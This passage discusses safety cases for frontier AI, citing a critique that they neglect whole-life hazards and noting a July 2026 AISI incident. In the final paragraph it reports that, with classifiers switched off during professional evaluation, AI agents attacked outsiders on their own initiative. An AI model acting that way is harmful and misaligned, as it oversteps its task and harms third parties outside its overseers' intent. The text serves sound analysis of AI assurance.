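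*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI take their name from industries such as nuclear power and aviation but often depart from those industries' methods, and that they rarely pay enough attention to hazards over a system's whole life. The criticism is fair for a document that a developer writes once to justify a release. It applies less to Clymer and colleagues, who treat a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

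But their example begins with a finished assistant and a malicious customer. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the classifiers were off, the users were professional evaluators, and the agents attacked outsiders on their own initiative. A safety case for the public product could have been entirely correct without covering any of this.
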